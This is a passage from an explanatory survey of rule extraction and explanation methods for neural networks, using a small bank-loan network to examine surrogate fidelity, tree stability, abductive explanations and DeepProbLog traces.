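- steady income and no past default
- no high debt and no past default

Together they are equivalent to the M-of-N rule, with a fidelity of 100%.

The last step is to prune the rules. Removing the first rule makes only row 101 wrong and lowers fidelity to 98%. The two remaining rules are the bank's own policy again. Removing the third rule too leaves only "steady income and no past default", with a fidelity of 95%. In this example, the decompositional method produces the same short surrogate as the tree.

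The result depends on units being either fully on or fully off, and Craven notes that in trained networks they often aren't. In row 110, A's activation is 0.73 and B's is 0.21. Suppose the output unit's bias were −3.9 instead of −2. The method would extract the same three rules, because one unit that is fully on would still be enough for approval (4 − 3.9 is positive). But with the real activations, the output unit's sum in row 110 would be about −0.1, and the network would refuse the loan. The same would happen in row 101. These two rows contain 22% of applicants, so the rules' fidelity would fall to 78%.

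The search can also become very large. Each of $n$ yes/no inputs can be true, false or absent in a rule, which makes $3^n$ possible rules. For a single unit, the sign of each weight eliminates either the true or the false option, which leaves $2^n$. With 30 inputs, this reduces about 206 trillion possible rules to about a billion. Many methods therefore limit the number of conditions in a rule, and may miss longer rules.

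The MofN method, which Towell and Shavlik developed for KBANN networks, reduces the search by grouping similar weights and treating those in each group as equal. This produces M-of-N rules because only the number of conditions met then matters within a group. For example, the single threshold neuron that makes the loan network's decisions has weights of 1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. If an applicant meets $k$ favourable conditions, the neuron's sum is $k-1.5$, which is positive when $k$ is at least 2. Grouping is accurate only if the weights already fall into clusters. This is likely in a KBANN network, because its starting weights come from rules, but other networks may need special training.

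Reading the weights can also guarantee that a rule always holds, which querying usually can't. Craven describes a method by Gallant that fixes the inputs named in a rule, lets all the others vary, and calculates the range of possible values for each unit. To check the rule "no high debt and no past default", the method would let steady income vary from 0 to 1. A's activation is then at least 0.27 and B's at least 0.82, so the output unit's sum is at least 2.3 and the network always approves.

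The method accepts only true rules, but it can reject some of them because it assumes that every hidden unit could be at its worst value at the same time, even though real inputs might never produce that combination.

Other methods produce a complete and exact set of rules. *NN2Rules* (2022) extracts a list of rules that has 100% fidelity by design and therefore the same accuracy as the network. A second version keeps only some of the rules and loses some fidelity, but on most of the data sets it agreed with the network more often than TREPAN did. The first few rules accounted for most of the fidelity, as in the loan example, where one of the three rules is enough for 95%.

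### Rules over what an image network has learned

These methods work best when every input already has a meaning, such as "past default". The inputs to an image network are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would explain nothing. For these networks, researchers therefore extract rules about hidden units and then try to find out what the units represent.

Most of this work uses convolutional networks, which apply small filters, called kernels, across the whole image. A kernel may respond strongly to a particular texture or object. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) treats kernels as logical conditions and approximates several layers of such a network with one logic program. The program's accuracy follows the network's, but the approximation loses some information, especially when it chains several layers together. The paper also finds that kernels in the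 last convolutional layer respond to groups of similar images, which split a class into recognisable subclasses.

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) turns the kernels' responses into yes/no values and learns rules that predict the image's class from them. It also names each condition after what the kernel responds to, so "52" becomes "bathtub" if kernel 52 responds to bathtubs. Townsend and his colleagues had named the conditions by hand, which takes a lot of time. Padalkar and colleagues report that training the network so that fewer kernels respond to each class makes the set of rules much smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity.

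The names given to kernels are a further approximation. A kernel labelled "bathtub" may also respond to sinks, and a rule using that label would then be easy to understand but wrong about what the network detects. Fidelity doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the predictions, not on the names.

These rules also replace only the network's final step, from detected features to a class, whereas the loan rule can replace the whole network. To apply a rule about bathtubs, the system must first run the image through the network to find out whether the bathtub kernel responds.

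Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are harder to simplify. They divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, explain that these networks lack separate concept detectors like the kernels in a convolutional network. Their system, NeSyViT, therefore adds a layer in which only a few units respond to any one image. It trains these units to give yes/no values for high-level visual concepts, then extracts rules over these units.

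The added layer resembles a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into a larger number of simpler features. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that researchers need such tools because networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A rule that treats such a neuron as a single condition will be hard to interpret.

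NeSyViT doesn't quite fit Stan and colleagues' definition of extraction, which requires the trained network to stay unchanged. Its rules describe a transformer with an extra layer, so they may not be faithful to the original transformer.

### Rules from a language model

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) present *NEUROLOGIC*, which extracts rules from any chosen layer of a network without first translating the layers before it. They claim it is the first method to extract global rules from a transformer. It works in three steps.

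First, it looks for units that respond more strongly to one class than to the others. For each unit, it picks the activation threshold $t$ with the highest purity. Purity is the share of examples in the class with activations at or above $t$ plus the share of all other examples with activations below $t$. It is about 1 for a unit that doesn't separate the class from the other examples and 2 for a unit that separates them perfectly. In the small loan network, unit A is on for 72 of every 75 approved applicants and off for every refused applicant, so its purity is 0.96 + 1 = 1.96.

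Next, the method keeps the best units for each class and records every combination of on and off units that occurs in the examples of that class. Each combination becomes a rule. This usually produces too many rules with too many conditions, so a decision-tree algorithm shortens them.

The last step, called grounding, describes the units in terms of the input. For data in a table, the description can be another decision tree that predicts when a unit is on. For text, the method hides individual words and checks whether the rule stops applying.

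Geng and colleagues first tested NEUROLOGIC on small fully connected networks against ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, two methods that work through a network layer by layer. The table gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Data set | Inputs | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 10 | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 90.3% (10.8) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 1,000 | 94.7% (48) | 94.7% (5.9) | 92.7% (5.8) |
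| Breast cancer, tumour type | 1,004 | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 92.0% (3.6) |
| Particles seen by a telescope | 10 | 87.4% (392) | 91.5% (7.4) | 90.8% (6.0) |

NEUROLOGIC was the fastest of the three. On tumour type, it took 2.3 seconds, compared with 175 for ECLAIRE and 285 for CGXPLAIN. But CGXPLAIN had higher fidelity on three of the four data sets, although some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

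The claim that NEUROLOGIC always gives the most concise rules is doubtful, since it needed three times as many rules as CGXPLAIN on XOR. Geng and colleagues also report that NEUROLOGIC's rules are much shorter, but the lengths they give for the other methods are probably totals for the whole rule set. For ECLAIRE on the telescope data, they list an average of 1,513 conditions per rule, which is hard to believe with ten inputs. Dividing that by the 392 rules gives a plausible 3.9. If the other figures are totals too, CGXPLAIN's rules for the telescope data contain about 12 conditions altogether and NEUROLOGIC's about 22.

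Choosing one test at a time can work poorly on XOR. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is high, so neither input predicts it alone. C5.0, a tree learner related to C4.5, found a single rule with 53% fidelity, barely better than guessing. TREPAN would probably have trouble because it also starts from the best single condition.

For the transformer, Geng and colleagues used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. It had been fine-tuned on about 5,000 Twitter posts to sort them into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They extracted a separate set of rules from each layer.

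| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Number of rules for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The model and the rules from its last layer were both 80.6% accurate, but they could still have made different predictions. If they were never wrong about the same post, they would disagree on almost 39% of posts, so equal accuracy is compatible with any fidelity from about 61% to 100%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because the rules use the model's own final-layer units.

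The rules from layer 6 also leave the most unexplained. They start from units whose values depend on all six layers, so they describe only how the model gets from its last layer to an emotion. Rules from layer 1 start much closer to the words but are right less than half as often.

Grounding shows what some of these units respond to. For sadness, the most important rule in the first two layers depends mainly on common words such as "the", "I" and "of" and on their position in the sentence. By layer 6, it depends on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". When Geng and colleagues used the words they had found to identify sad posts, the F1 score was 0.50. This was better than the 0.30 of an existing dictionary of emotional words, but the version people can read is still far less reliable than one would expect from the 80.6%.

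DistilBERT is also small. The 13-billion-parameter model that *ChopChop* used to write code is about 200 times larger, and it chooses among thousands of possible tokens at every step, while DistilBERT chooses among only four emotions. A full set of rules for such a model would probably be too long to read. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead looks for rules that describe individual features in a transformer's attention layers, not the whole model's behaviour.

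## How far does a simplified model tell the truth about the network?

The bank's network approves every applicant with a steady income, no high debt and a past default (row 101). The two-test loan tree approves only applicants with a steady income and no past default, so anyone who took it as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that nobody with a past default gets a loan.

The tree's fidelity is 95% over all applicants. Among the 15% with a past default, it is about 87%, because the network approves two in every 15 of them and the tree approves none. Among the defaulters who got a loan, it is zero, and an auditor checking whether the bank keeps its own rule would look for these people.

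Calegari and colleagues expect a surrogate to have "high fidelity", but fidelity is an average over some chosen distribution of inputs, and the errors can all fall in the group that someone is asking about. The overall figure does set a limit on this. If the overall fidelity is $F$ and a group makes up a share $s$ of all inputs, the fidelity within the group is at least

$$1-\frac{1-F}{s}.$$

This gives at least 67% for the bank's defaulters. It guarantees nothing for any group smaller than 5% of applicants, such as row 101, which holds only 2%.

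### Other groups and other places

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity separately for groups defined by race or sex. They trained neural networks on four data sets and fitted a small decision tree to each network. On law-school records, where the network predicts who will pass the bar exam, the lowest fidelity among five racial groups was 11.5 percentage points below the average. On the other three data sets, the gap was only about one point. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, so a developer has to measure fidelity for every group.

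Fidelity can also drop when the population changes, even if both models stay the same. The loan tree differs from the network only in rows 000 and 101, so its fidelity at any branch of the bank is 100% minus the share of applicants in those two rows. At a branch next to a university, 40% of applicants might be students with no steady income, no high debt and no past default (row 000). The network would approve all of these students and the tree would refuse them, so the tree's fidelity at that branch would be at most 60%.

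Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) tested this on real records in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. They fitted rules to a five-layer network using data from one place, then measured fidelity on data from another. MUSE, an existing method, selects rules that agree with the network on the data it is given. Their method, ROPE, also makes small random changes to each case and counts a rule as wrong if the network's output differs from the rule's on any changed version.

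| Prediction | Second place | MUSE | ROPE, one set of rules | ROPE, one set per cluster of similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime while on bail | another state | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Graduating on time | another school district | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Diabetes | another county | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

On the school data, the MUSE rules ended up agreeing with the network about as often as a coin toss would. ROPE's single sets of rules started with lower fidelity than MUSE's, but their fidelity fell much less. ROPE's developers made this comparison, and even their best rules disagreed with the network on more than a fifth of cases at the second location.

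Fidelity can stay stable on unfamiliar data even when the network has become unreliable, so a stable figure can be misleading. In the short study *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear formula to a network that predicts house prices. Both models were trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the formula reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. In the lowest tenth of incomes it reproduced only 29%. In the highest tenth it again reproduced about 65%, although the network had become unreliable there and predicted actual prices less accurately than the formula did.

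### Behaviour and computation

A surrogate can agree with the network on every input and still reach its answers differently. Sawant and Krejčí discuss this problem for transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model in a more readable form. A transcoder may predict the layer's outputs through shortcuts or memorised features that the layer doesn't use, and may fail on unfamiliar data as a result. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how they respond to small changes in the input.

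But many questions don't depend on the mechanism. An auditor checking whether the bank lends to defaulters needs only the network's decisions, and so does an applicant asking whether paying off her debt would get her a loan.

This reply works only for inputs on which someone has compared the two models. Suppose again that every old file with a past default also contains a letter from a debt collector. A surrogate that relies on the letter would have 100% fidelity on the old files, even if the network uses only the default. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that rules with high fidelity can for this reason misstate the role of a sensitive attribute such as race.

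Testing both models on altered files would expose the difference. If the auditor removes the letter and leaves the default, the surrogate changes its answer and the network doesn't. Lakkaraju and colleagues build such tests into their measure of error. For each case, they take the largest disagreement between surrogate and model under any permitted change to the inputs, then average this over all cases. If the average is $\epsilon$, a permitted change to a single input moves the two outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average, because the two models differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average both before and after the change.

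So some questions that seem to require looking inside the network can be answered just by testing it on inputs that the old files don't contain. But finding out which units a developer would have to change to correct a fault, for example, does require looking inside.

### Is an imperfect surrogate worth having?

Rudin argues that if a surrogate agreed with the network completely, people could use it instead and wouldn't need the network. But if it agrees only 90% of the time, she says, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust the surrogate, and therefore can't trust the network either.

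The loan network illustrates the first half. The rule "at least two of the three conditions" makes all the same decisions, so the bank could use it instead of the network, unless it needs the probabilities, for example to charge riskier borrowers more. Rudin argues that such cases are common. She writes that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but was only as accurate as three rules about age and past crimes. She therefore proposes a policy, restated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without showing that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

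Her conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, replacing the network with TREPAN's tree would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. Whether the network is unnecessary depends on how much that loss matters.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because some conclusions hold despite the surrogate's errors. The two-test tree refuses all defaulters. By the formula above, it disagrees with the network on at most a third of them, so the network approves at most a third. An auditor who suspected the bank of lending to most defaulters could rule that out without knowing where the tree's errors are.

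Balagopalan and colleagues prove a related result about gaps in approval rates between two groups. The surrogate's gap differs from the network's by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. The loan tree approves 82.4% of applicants without a past default and none of those with one. The network's approval rate is 3.5 points higher for the first group and 13.3 points higher for the second, so its gap is 9.8 points smaller, at about 72.5. Someone who knew only the tree and a rough limit on its errors could still conclude that the network treats the groups very differently.

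A surrogate is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none, because someone can check a suspected fault directly on the network. For example, one tree with three tests approves everyone with a steady income unless they have both high debt and a past default. It is wrong only about row 000, so its fidelity is 97%. An auditor reading it would notice that some defaulters get loans, and she could confirm this by running row 101 through the network. If the tree had been wrong about that row, she would have wasted one query. The two-test tree would give her no reason to check it.

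The objection is harder to answer for individual applicants. The two-test tree and the network both refuse the applicant in row 111, who has a steady income, high debt and a past default. But the default alone is enough for refusal only in the tree. The bank could check that the two models agree on her case and still give her a wrong reason. Rudin suggests calling simplified models summaries of predictions instead of explanations, and accepts that they are useful as summaries.

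### Trees that change with the sample

Two surrogates can have almost the same fidelity and give opposite impressions of the network. The 97% tree above grants loans to some defaulters but to nobody without a steady income, whereas the 98% tree from the previous section rejects every defaulter and accepts some people without a steady income.

A method's choice between the two trees may depend on chance. The 97% tree is wrong about row 000 and the 98% tree is wrong about row 101, so the tree that scores higher on a given sample is the one with fewer applicants in the row it gets wrong. In random samples of 100 applicants, the less faithful tree would score higher about a quarter of the time, and the two would tie about one time in six.

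Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) measured this effect in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*. They trained one random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on each of two medical data sets and kept it fixed. They then extracted 100 trees of depth three, each from a fresh set of 1,000 artificial examples labelled by the forest. Two trees counted as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the cut-off values differed.

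On breast X-ray data, the most common tree appeared in 44 of the 100 runs. At least 27 runs produced a tree that began with a test of the growth's edge instead of its shape. On a second breast-cancer data set, with 30 numerical features, the most common tree appeared only 11 times.

More examples largely solve this problem. To separate two competing trees, Zhou and colleagues require a sample size of

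$$n>\frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the trees' average errors, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that difference from case to case, and $z$ sets the level of confidence (1.645 for 95%). For the two loan trees, $d$ is 0.01 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.05, which gives about 2,700 examples. Halving the difference would quadruple that number. When Zhou and colleagues let the sample grow in this way, up to a maximum of 100,000, the commonest tree appeared in all 100 runs on the X-ray data and in 94 on the other.

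Their models were random forests, but the method only queries the model, so trees extracted from neural networks are probably just as unstable. The examples TREPAN generates help keep the lower parts of its trees stable, but it can choose the first test using as few as 1,000 examples, no more than the unstable trees had. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that earlier studies of extracted trees mostly ignored stability.

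*Approximation Trees* (2018) distinguishes a tree that only describes another model from one that replaces it. The structure of a descriptive tree may reflect the sample more than the model, which is a defect. A tree that replaces the model makes the decisions itself, so it is a correct account of them even if its structure is partly due to chance.

Stability doesn't make a surrogate true, either. With a large enough sample, a method that compares the two loan trees will choose the 98% tree nearly every time. That tree doesn't show the loans to defaulters, so it would consistently give the auditor the same wrong impression.

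She could get a better answer by asking only about defaulters. The network approves defaulters with a steady income and no high debt and refuses the others, so a tree with two tests describes these decisions exactly. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a surrogate can combine simplicity and fidelity more easily if it covers fewer inputs.

### Exact explanations of single decisions

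An abductive explanation covers a single decision. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, define it as a minimal set of the case's input values that guarantees the network's output, whatever values the other inputs take. Minimal means that removing any value from the set would break the guarantee, though a different set with fewer values may exist.

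For row 101, the explanation is "steady income and no high debt". These two values guarantee approval because the network also approves row 100, which differs only in the past default. Neither value is enough alone, since the network refuses row 111, which has steady income, and row 001, which has no high debt. The default doesn't appear in the explanation, so an auditor can see that it doesn't affect the decision for such applicants, which violates the bank's rule.

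For the refused applicant in row 111, the explanation is "high debt and past default". Her income makes no difference, because the network also refuses row 011. The explanation names both problems because neither guarantees refusal on its own.

The standard method finds an explanation by deletion.

1. Start with all the values in the case.
2. Free one input, so that it can take any value, and keep the remaining ones fixed.
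3. Ask a solver whether any values of the freed inputs would change the network's decision.
4. If none would, leave the input free. Otherwise fix it again.
5. Continue until every input has had its turn.

In row 101, freeing steady income would allow row 001, which the network refuses, so the method fixes it again. Freeing high debt would allow row 111, which the network also refuses, so the method fixes that value again too. Freeing the default allows only row 100, which the network approves, so the method drops the default.

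The order in which the method frees features can change which explanation it finds. An applicant in row 100 meets all three favourable conditions, and any two of them guarantee approval, so there are three abductive explanations. If the method frees income first, it finds "no high debt and no past default". If it frees the default first, it finds "steady income and no high debt".

With three yes/no inputs, the solver could try every combination. For larger networks, Gomes and colleagues translate each neuron into linear inequalities plus a yes/no variable for whether the neuron is active. A standard optimisation program then searches for a combination of inputs that changes the decision. If it shows that none exists, the guarantee is as strong as a mathematical proof.

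They also add a faster check, which calculates a range of values for every neuron, much as Gallant's method does. In the small two-unit loan network, it shows that the output unit's sum is at least 1.78 for anyone with a steady income and no high debt, so no search is needed. Because the ranges can be too wide, the check can prove that an input is unnecessary but not that it is necessary, so they use the solver when the check fails.

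### The cost of a guarantee

Gomes and colleagues timed both versions on a laptop. The table divides their total times by the number of cases they explained.

| Data set | Inputs | Network | Time per explanation, solver only | Time per explanation, ranges first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 6 layers of 6 neurons | 0.09 s | 0.12 s |
| Sonar signals | 60 | 8 layers of 12 | 7.7 s | 2.8 s |
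| Small images of digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 4 layers of 8 | 73 s | 122 s |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 6 layers of 8 | 459 s | 126 s |

All of these networks have fewer than 100 neurons. On MNIST, two extra layers made the solver-only version about six times slower, while the faster version took about two minutes per case with or without them. Gomes and colleagues write that their extra steps add little overhead, but this is not true of their own MNIST results. On the larger MNIST network, time spent in the solver fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 over 20 cases, but the total was still 2,513 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent outside the solver, at roughly 0.16 seconds per pixel.

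Two other recent papers report similar limits. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) studies networks whose neurons exchange yes/no pulses. The original method took hours, and the researchers also tried a different type of solver. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested VeriX, a leading program for abductive explanations, on digit images of 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. The network had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons, because too many runs exceeded the time limit with a larger one. VeriX's running time grew only moderately with the number of layers.

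The difficulty is partly inherent. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the questions put to the solver are NP-complete, so no known method answers all of them quickly. Its method explains a smaller, simplified network first, then restores detail step by step until the explanation is provably minimal for the original network too.

*FAME* (2026) uses approximate ranges throughout, which makes it less exact but lets it handle larger networks. It produced what it describes as the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common design for image recognition, on a data set where exact methods are not practical. An explanation that passes such a check still guarantees the output, but it can presumably include pixels that an exact method would drop, because the ranges are too wide.

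### What an abductive explanation leaves out

The guarantee covers every combination of the free inputs, including combinations that never occur. For row 110 (steady income, high debt, no default), the explanation is "steady income and no past default". If no applicant ever matched row 010, "no past default" would be enough in practice. The definition still counts row 010, so the explanation is longer than the applicant needs.

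An abductive explanation also doesn't cover the whole policy. In the loan example, "steady income and no high debt" is a true rule about the network, but it covers only the 52% of applicants in rows 100 and 101. The three explanations for row 100 together describe all the approvals, but a large network could have far too many explanations to collect or read.

An abductive explanation covers only the decision, so it can't distinguish the network's confident approval at 0.95 in row 100 from its marginal one at 0.55 in row 101. It also doesn't describe the computation, because every network that makes the same eight decisions has the same abductive explanations, however it works inside. So the objection about mechanism still applies, even though the guarantee removes the surrogate's errors about behaviour.

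Finally, an explanation can be exact and still mean little to its reader. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes that explanations in terms of raw inputs such as pixels are hard to interpret, and uses named concepts instead. Concepts are much easier to read than pixels, but their names can mislead, as the names given to kernels can.

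## What is explained when the logic does the reasoning at run time?

An abductive explanation proves that certain inputs guarantee a decision, but it doesn't describe how the system computes it. In hybrid systems, people write part of the computation as a logic program. A network recognises symbols in the input, and the program derives the answer from them at run time. The two headings of the 2020 survey fit these systems badly, because the rules do more than constrain the network and nobody builds a simpler model to imitate it.

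### Constraints and definitions

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reading a logical statement as a constraint, which limits which values may occur together, and reading it as a definition, which specifies how to derive one value from others.

Their example is an alarm that should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. On the constraint reading, developers train three networks, one each for burglary, earthquake and alarm, and penalise inconsistent outputs. After training, the alarm network can still go off when the other two detect neither a burglary nor an earthquake. On the definition reading, one network processes video and another processes seismic sensor data. A program computes the alarm from their outputs, so the alarm can't contradict them.

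The bank can use its rule, "past default implies no approval", as a constraint or as part of a logic program. As a constraint, the rule doesn't determine what happens to applicants who haven't defaulted, so 16 policies satisfy it. Logic programs usually treat whatever they can't derive as false. If the bank defines refusal by this rule alone, the program refuses every defaulter and approves everyone else, which leaves only one policy. But if the bank forgets a ground for refusal, such as forged documents, the program will approve applicants it should have refused, and its record will show only that no ground for refusal applied.

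Derkinderen and colleagues associate constraints with soft penalties and definitions with rules that always hold. The hard layers described earlier are an exception, since they enforce a constraint on every output. But a hard layer for the bank's rule determines only the decisions about defaulters, and the network still decides about the other 85% of applicants. A program derives every decision, so it can give a derivation for every applicant.

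The program also has to run for every prediction, whereas a penalty adds no computation after training. Working backwards from the question reduces the amount of computation. Suppose a system adds two handwritten digits. Writing out the addition rule for every pair of digits and every possible sum gives 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 copies, but the system needs only five of them to find out whether the digits sum to 4.

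### One query, step by step

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) adds the neural predicate to ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. A neural predicate is a statement whose probability comes from a neural network.

Suppose the bank's networks read each fact about an applicant from its own scanned page. The bank writes its policy as a program, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

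```
refuse :- past_default.
refuse :- high_debt, not steady_income.
```

Applicants are approved unless the program refuses them. For one applicant, the networks give steady income a probability of 0.9, high debt 0.7 and past default 0.2. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system answers a query such as "refuse?".

1. It works backwards from the query and keeps only the rules and facts that could help to prove it. If the program also contained the bank's mortgage rules, they would drop out here.
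2. It runs the networks on the pages it needs and enters their outputs as probabilities.
3. It turns the remaining rules into one formula: past default, or high debt without steady income.
4. It compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications and calculates the result.

The result is the total probability of all combinations of facts in which the query is true, the same kind of sum that semantic loss uses.

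There are two ways to prove that the bank refuses this applicant. One is a past default, with a probability of 0.2. The other is high debt without steady income, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Adding the two would count cases with both problems twice, so the system has to allow for the overlap of 0.014, which gives a refusal probability of 0.256.

For some queries, no two proofs can both be true, so their probabilities can be added. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, two images show a 0 and a 1, and the query is whether they sum to 1. The network gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the correct digits, 0 and 1, and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 to the reverse order, 1 and 0. The probability of the query is therefore (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

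### What a reader gets from the trace

The query itself returns only a probability. But the program and the networks' outputs contain everything needed for a trace, the record of how the system reached its answer. For the loan applicant, it would look like this:

| Step | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Network reads the income page | steady income | 0.90 |
| Network reads the debt page | high debt | 0.70 |
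| Network reads the page on earlier loans | past default | 0.20 |
| First rule | refuse because of past default | 0.20 |
| Second rule | refuse because of high debt without steady income | 0.07 |
| Overlap | both grounds apply | 0.014 |
| Answer | refuse | 0.256 |
| Answer | approve | 0.744 |

Anyone can check the last five rows with a calculator. People can also correct a wrong symbol, as Marra and colleagues suggest. If a clerk checks the third page and finds no default, the probability of refusal falls to 0.07. If she finds instead that the applicant has no steady income, it rises to 0.76 and the decision changes.

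The system can also show which page to check first. To train the networks, DeepProbLog calculates how fast the answer changes with each reading. For this applicant, the rate is 0.93 for past default, −0.56 for steady income and 0.08 for high debt, so misreading the debt page would hardly change the answer.

None of this is possible with semantic loss or another penalty, because these leave no rules in the deployed system. Marra and colleagues add that a network that replaces the program might not combine probabilities correctly. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability that both occur is 0.14, but a network whose output is only required to be between 0 and 1 may give a different number.

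The program multiplies correctly, but the 0.07 in the second rule is right only if the readings of income and debt are independent, an assumption the trace doesn't show. One poor scan could make both readings wrong together, and then the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.1. Marra and colleagues stress that the developer chooses to assume independence, and that neuro-symbolic systems in general don't require it.

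Traces can also become too long to read. Manhaeve and colleagues note that a program for adding digits can handle longer numbers without new training. But 1,000 pairs of whole numbers sum to 999, and each pair is a separate proof. A readable trace would have to show only the most probable few. If the network is confident, this omits little, because one proof has nearly all the probability. In the example with the 0 and the 1, the correct proof accounts for 96% of the answer's probability.

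Some answers have several good reasons at once. In a game that Manhaeve and colleagues use as an example, a player flips two coins and draws a ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for one coin and 0.2 for the other, and the ball is red half the time, so the probability of winning is 0.96. A trace would list all three possible reasons for a win but would not show which of them occurred.

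The most serious limit is that the first three rows of the loan table show what the networks produced but not why. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logic and the network each treat the other as a black box, which makes the system easy to train but means that the trace does not extend into the network. If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, the trace will look just as tidy but describe the applicant wrongly.

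### Markov logic networks and the 2020 classification

Markov logic networks contain no neural network, despite their name. In these models, a state of the world becomes more probable the more weight its true formulas have. If formula $i$ has weight $w_i$ and is true in $n_i$ cases, the probability of the state is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i n_i\Big).$$

Suppose the bank's rule about defaults is the only formula and has a weight of 1.87. Refusing a defaulter satisfies the rule and approving one breaks it, so the odds of refusal are $e^{1.87}\approx6.5$ to 1. The model approves about 13% of defaulters, the same share as the original loan network.

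Everything in this model can be inspected, but the weights are harder to interpret once there are several, because the effect of each rule also depends on the others. If the bank adds "steady income implies approval" with a weight of 1, the probability of approval for a defaulter with a steady income rises to 29%, even though the weight of the first rule hasn't changed.

Calegari and colleagues classed Markov logic networks as transparent boxes but put DeepProbLog under logic as constraint. ProbLog has no black-box component, so it would also be a transparent box. DeepProbLog is ProbLog with neural networks supplying some of the probabilities, which makes it a transparent box with black boxes attached to its inputs. Markov logic can be extended in the same way, and Marra and colleagues list several neural versions of it. These would presumably no longer count as transparent boxes, although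 their formulas are just as readable as before.

The classification does fit the survey's own definition, since DeepProbLog's rules restrict what the system can conclude. DeepProbLog also resembles a constraint method during training. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) describes it as similar to semantic loss but with a more expressive logic. If the bank's files show that it approved the applicant above, DeepProbLog's training loss is $-\ln0.744\approx0.30$. Semantic loss would be the same for a formula that describes when the bank approves.

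But the classification is misleading about explanation. Calegari and colleagues describe how a Markov logic network can answer a "why" question with a proof, but they don't mention this for DeepProbLog, which also derives its answers from proofs. Instead, they credit DeepProbLog with informativeness and fairness by analogy with systems that learn new rules. They don't credit it with trustworthiness, although it can't draw a conclusion that its program doesn't support, and they do credit this to networks trained with penalties, which can break their rules.

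### Explaining the symbols as well

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, try to continue the explanation into the network. They consider systems in which a network $N$ reads each of $n$ inputs separately and a set of rules $R$ derives the conclusion:

$$c=R\big(N(x_1),\dots,N(x_n)\big).$$

Their method first finds an abductive explanation of the conclusion in terms of symbols. For each symbol in that explanation, it then finds an abductive explanation of the network's reading in terms of pixels. The complete explanation consists of all these pixels.

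The worked example compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101. The system infers that the first number is not greater than the second. The leading digits alone guarantee this, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. The method therefore only has to explain why the network classified the first number's leading digit as 0 and the second's as 1, and can ignore the other four images.

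Suppose an applicant in the bank's files has a steady income, high debt and a past default. Under the program's rules, the default alone guarantees refusal, so the method drops the pages on income and debt and searches the third page for the pixels that make the network output "past default".

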